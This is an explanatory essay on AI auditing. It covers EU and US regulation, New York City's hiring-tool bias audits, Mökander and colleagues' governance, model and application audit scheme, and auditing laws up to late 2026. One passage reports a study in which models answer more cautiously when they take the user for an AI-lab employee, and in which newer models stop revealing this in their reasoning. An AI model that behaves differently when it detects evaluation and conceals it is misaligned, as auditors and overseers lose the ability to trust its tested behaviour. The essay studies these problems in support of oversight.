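This is largely true of the US bill, which banned no uses and asked companies to consider whether to limit any themselves, but it is false of the EU proposal. Mökander's own thesis describes unacceptable-risk systems as "straight out banned", with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's annual turnover for breaking the ban. The word "limit" is also wrong, because a provider could not sell a high-risk system until it had passed an assessment.

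The authors may have meant that neither proposal opposed automated decisions in general, which would be fair. None of their six lessons depends on the mistake, but it hides an important difference. A ban prohibits a purpose no matter how carefully the provider documents it, whereas an ethics-based auditor cannot reject a client's purpose.

### What became of the two proposals

The authors doubted that the US bill would advance, and the 2022 House version died in committee, according to *US HB6580* (2022) from the legislation tracker LegiScan. AGORA's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) describes a September 2023 version, which also never became law.

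Senator Ron Wyden and seven colleagues introduced the latest Senate version, the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025*, on 25 June 2025. A House version followed that September. LegiScan lists the Senate bill as still in committee and shows no progress on the House bill since its referral. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The EU proposal became law in 2024, after substantial changes. According to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), ChatGPT's release in November 2022 surprised European policymakers and prompted some of these changes. The high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The conformity assessments that Mökander and Axente analysed are therefore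 largely untested.

### Compulsory audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates or employees that the tools will be used.

The audit required by Local Law 144 uses an "impact ratio" to compare how groups fare by sex and race. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

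For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and, by early November 2024, had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The reports covered only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of them use software to track applicants, often with some automation. The city kept no public collection of audits that the team knew of, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

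The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide latitude in deciding whether it covers their tools. An earlier study that Gerchick and colleagues summarise used the term "null compliance" for cases where an employer publishes nothing and an outsider cannot tell whether it is breaking the law or has no tool that needs an audit. The EU's planned database may help outsiders find high-risk systems, but the authorities will still have to catch providers that wrongly leave theirs out.

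In the earlier study, 96 per cent of the 386 published impact ratios were above 0.8. But when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data, they found that many tools could fall below that level. Suppose that, in the example above, another 40 applicants did not state their sex and the tool advanced 10 of them. The published ratio would still be 0.8, but the women's actual ratio would be 0.71 if all 40 were women and 0.93 if all were men.

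Two of the study's six authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results. Its conclusion that the audits are inadequate tests of bias also fits the law's loose instructions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not settle whether an auditor must examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. They also let the auditor largely decide what evidence to use and how to interpret it.

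In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The firm advises employers on such rules.

The responsible agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

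## Auditing large language models at three levels

Unlike an auditor testing a hiring tool under New York City's law, an auditor of a large language model does not know what the system is for or whom it affects. Developers train these models on a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues, and other companies then adapt them for tasks as different as translation, coding and medical diagnosis. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) argue that existing audits cannot deal with this uncertainty about a model's uses and effects.

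A general-purpose model has no single purpose for a functionality audit to examine, and an impact audit would have to cover products that other companies may not have built yet. Models also acquire abilities their developers did not predict. When harm occurs, it is often unclear whether the developer or the company that adapted the model is responsible.

Mökander and his co-authors argue that auditors should examine language models as well as the products built on them, because developers are better placed to deal with some risks before release. For example, if users can get a model to repeat home addresses from its training text, every product built on it may inherit the flaw, and the companies selling those products usually cannot retrain the model.

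### Seven claims about what an audit needs

The authors reviewed 126 documents on AI auditing and consulted more than 20 researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers. They defend seven claims:

1. Compliance checks alone are not enough. Standards for language models had yet to emerge, and rules written for one sector do not fit a model that people use in many.
2. Auditors must be external. Internal auditors may collude with colleagues, and managers under competitive pressure may ignore findings that threaten the business.
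3. Developers must collaborate. Outsiders often cannot see the model or its training data, and developers have most of the expertise.
4. Audits must cover both the organisation and the technology. Looking at the organisation will not reveal every flaw in a model, while problems such as careless data collection start with how the developer works.
5. Technical audits need new methods, because auditors designed the old ones for systems with a specific function in a well-defined setting.
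6. Model audits are central. Developers know little about how others will use a model, so they need to establish its limits and tell those users about them.
7. Monitoring must continue after release, because unexpected abilities can appear later and some models keep changing as they receive new data.

Mökander and his co-authors want audits to be collaborative but also want outsiders to conduct them, and these demands are hard to reconcile. Independent testers carry out adversarial audits without privileged access, mainly to expose harm. In a collaborative audit, the developer provides access and help, and the main aim is assurance. Mökander and his co-authors cite earlier research to argue that audits work best when both sides collaborate. But one of their own examples, the Gender Shades study, was an adversarial audit, and it led companies to improve their facial-analysis systems.

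An auditor who helps shape a developer's next model may later have to judge the results of their own advice. Mökander and his co-authors accept that people can reasonably doubt the independence of collaborative audits, whoever conducts them, but they propose no specific safeguard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, using standard contracts to stop companies shopping for lenient auditors, and making people wait before moving between auditing and industry.

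Brundage and colleagues also point to penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its computer systems and then works with them to fix what they find. So an auditor can cooperate with a developer and still test its model aggressively. This eases the concern that cooperation weakens testing more than the concern that auditors depend financially on developers, since the developer usually still pays for the audit.

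### The three audits and the access they need

Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of the developer, the trained model and the products built on it.

| Audit | Access the auditor needs | What comes out | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: the developer | Staff, premises, internal records, training data and methods | A full report on weaknesses, with some evidence selected for outsiders | Managers and directors; regulators and product developers see the selected evidence |
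| Model: the trained model before release | The model itself, its training data and methods | A description of abilities and limits | The developer and companies building on the model |
| Application: a product built on the model | Often only inputs, outputs and public documents | Findings on purpose and impact, and logs of how the product behaves | The public, at least in summary; the logs go back to the developer |

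The 2023 article calls the access for governance audits "white-box". In technical work, this usually means access to the inside of a model, including its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, uses the term in roughly this sense and calls surrounding material, such as the training data, "outside-the-box". The 2023 article borrows a classification in which white-box access extends to the company's people and records, and full access to the model alone counts as medium.

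### Governance audits

A governance auditor reviews whether the developer's management and quality controls can catch the risks of language models, creates an audit trail of how the developer designed, trained and tested the model, and maps who is responsible for what. The AstraZeneca audit looked at similar things, but in a company that mainly used AI for its own work.

Suppose a developer is about to license a new model, and a software company plans to use it in a hiring assistant that summarises CVs and ranks applicants. The governance auditor finds that, according to the developer's records, the model may be used in recruitment only if a person checks each ranking. The auditor also finds that nobody is responsible for handling problems that customers report. The directors appoint someone, and the software company receives the conditions of use.

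Mökander and his co-authors argue that publishing the results of governance audits stops companies from covering up bad findings, but they also expect the full reports to stay private, as such reports usually do. Outsiders would therefore have to rely on evidence selected for them.

### Model audits

A model auditor cannot test every future use. One option is to examine properties that do not depend on the use, such as gaps in the training data, but large data sets are expensive and difficult to search. The authors see more promise in testing the model on many possible uses and combining the results. They recommend at least four properties:

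- **Performance** is how well the model does a range of tasks. The authors suggest collections of tests such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench.
- **Robustness** is how well it handles unusual or hostile inputs.
- **Information security** is how hard it is to extract training data from the model. One metric, called exposure, estimates how far a model has memorised rare sequences, but auditors need both the model and its training text to use it.
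- **Truthfulness** includes how often the model makes false statements and how bad the worst ones are. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on 38 subjects, gives a percentage score.

Leading models have outgrown SuperGLUE, BIG-bench and TruthfulQA, so these tests are now mainly of historical interest, while the four properties remain more relevant. "Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" listed the tests as examples and noted that models quickly reach the top of such tests.

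In the hiring example, the model auditor asks the model to summarise 1,000 CVs and finds that it invents a qualification in 30 of the summaries. The developer reduces the problem but cannot remove it, and records it in the model card, a short document on a model's uses, tests and limits. The software company now knows about a fault it might otherwise have learned about from its customers.

Even with better tests, it would remain unclear whether anyone can measure a concept like truthfulness. This is a problem of construct validity, or how well a metric measures what it is meant to measure. A model could score well on general questions and still invent qualifications, and the authors acknowledge that a good TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of truthfulness in specialised fields. People also disagree about what truth and fairness are, and developers may train a model to do well on whichever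 test an auditor chooses.

Mökander and his co-authors reply that courts settle disputes about truth every day without resolving the philosophical debate, and that some measures are better than others. This answer is convincing for the CV test, because the auditor can compare each summary with the original. It is less convincing for a model's truthfulness in general, since someone has to choose the questions and decide how much each error matters.

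Auditors also have to consider whether a model behaves normally during a test, because models now show signs of recognising who is testing them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

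Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors probably need both methods, but neither shows how a model would behave in a rare and dangerous situation that it does not recognise as a test.

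### Application audits

An application auditor first asks whether a product's purpose is legal and ethical, and whether it fits the model developer's intended uses. The auditor then assesses the product's effects on users, other groups and the environment, using trials before release and monitoring afterwards. Mökander and colleagues think the application level is the best place to look for discrimination, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country.

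The hiring assistant's auditor reads the model card's warning about invented qualifications. Recruiters see only the summaries, so the software company agrees to show the original CV beside each one. Six months after release, logs show that the assistant ranks applicants with foreign degrees below others who are equally qualified. The company sends the logs to the developer, which traces the pattern to the model, retrains it and updates the model card. At the next governance audit, the auditor checks whether the developer routinely deals with such reports or acted only because a customer complained.

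Mökander and his co-authors write that an unlawful or unethical product should not be on the market, and that if a product's impact is unacceptable, its owner must redesign or withdraw it. This is stricter than the 2021 scheme, in which an auditor could question a client's purpose but not reject it. They do not say who would enforce the decision.

Mökander and his co-authors want governance and model audits to be mandatory for every company that develops and distributes language models. They want application audits to be more selective, but give no rule for choosing which products to audit. In their conclusion, they also advise developers to demand application audits of products built on their models, perhaps as a condition of access, which seems inconsistent with selective auditing.

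Mökander and his co-authors also considered auditing the organisations behind these products, but decided there were too many for this to be practical. In the example, auditors would not examine whether the software company trains its staff or rewards them for ignoring complaints.

### Who would do the auditing

The article lists five ways to organise independent audits, each with a model from another field:

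- private firms that the developer chooses and pays, as in financial auditing
- a government agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration for medicines
- an industry body that member companies fund but do not run, like the British Safety Council for workplace safety
- non-profit organisations that live on grants and donations, like the Rainforest Alliance for forestry
- an international organisation that member countries fund, like the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear medicine.

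Private auditing firms have a reason to innovate but depend on good relations with their clients. A government agency could be more uniform and independent, but also slower, and other countries might not accept its judgement. Different organisations could also do different audits, since reviewing a company's management and testing a model require different skills.

The authors say they do not choose between these arrangements. They write that an audit is only as good as the institution behind it, but also that their scheme's effectiveness does not depend on institutional design. These claims contradict each other, and the first is more convincing. Their advice to developers does favor an independent industry body, which like-minded companies would set up and fund.

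### What existed by the end of 2026

In 2023 the authors criticised the proposed EU AI Act for lacking anything like a governance or model audit. The final Act partly fills that gap. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, groups parts of the Act with American state laws that generally leave developers to assess and disclose their own risks.

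Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these EU duties. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, the code specifies when developers need an independent assessment. So the EU requires something like a model audit, but an outsider does it only in some cases.

Elsewhere, outside testing has mostly been voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, was cautious in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes using outside assessments "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that full audits of leading AI developers did not yet exist. Most evaluators could only send inputs to a model and read the outputs, like ordinary users. They usually tested it once, under a confidential contract, and rarely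 examined the company's management or safety culture.

Even with these limited tests, government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. This is more direct evidence of benefit than the AstraZeneca study provided, though it comes from technical tests rather than a review of principles and procedures.

Brundage and colleagues cite the 2023 article among the work they build on, and they also want auditors to examine whole companies. They add four levels of assurance to show how much trust an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which is the best that current practice achieves, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Several of the authors work for groups that evaluate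 models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit from more demand for audits.

The 2023 scheme also has a weakness in its timing. Its model audit takes place once, before release, and continuous monitoring happens only at the application level. But developers often update their models, so an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Companies may also use powerful models internally without ever releasing them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with conditions and to lapse automatically if those conditions stop holding.

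Illinois has gone furthest towards a compulsory governance audit. A law signed in July 2026 covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), these companies must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028, to check their compliance with the law and their internal controls. They must publish a redacted report and send it to state authorities. A company that skips the audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations.

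The developer will still write part of its own baseline, because the law requires it to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. As in ethics-based auditing, the auditor may have little basis for objecting if that plan is lawful but too weak.

Two California laws signed in September set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and require a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). After that date, unregistered auditors may not audit compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared California's rules would diverge from national and international standards.

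In November, state officials recommended going further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) calls for the state, instead of the companies, to set baseline standards, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. That would address the weakness in the Illinois baseline, but it is not yet law.

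The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would also require independent audits, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September none of the AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor.

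Some developers have offered more than the law demands. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside leading AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing development. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. The company could redact sensitive information, but it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

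This is close to the collaborative audit that the Oxford team wanted, and it has revived the doubts about independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because auditors who work beside a company's staff may come to see things their way. Chiodo agreed about the danger but thought auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files can be as little help as none. He also wants an audit team to have a counterpart for every role in the development team, but qualified people are hard to find. That much contact with staff seems bound to carry some risk of capture, so rules on pay, publication and job moves matter more as access improves.

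Diakopoulos also argues that audits produce information that regulators, courts or the public still have to use. Miranda Bogen, who used to lead responsible-AI strategy at Meta and is now at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also describes a September paper she co-wrote, which warns that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

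The hiring assistant shows how large that gap could be. The Illinois law defines a catastrophe as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor could therefore find the model's developer fully compliant with the law while the assistant kept ranking people with foreign degrees too low. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk hiring systems would address this problem more directly.
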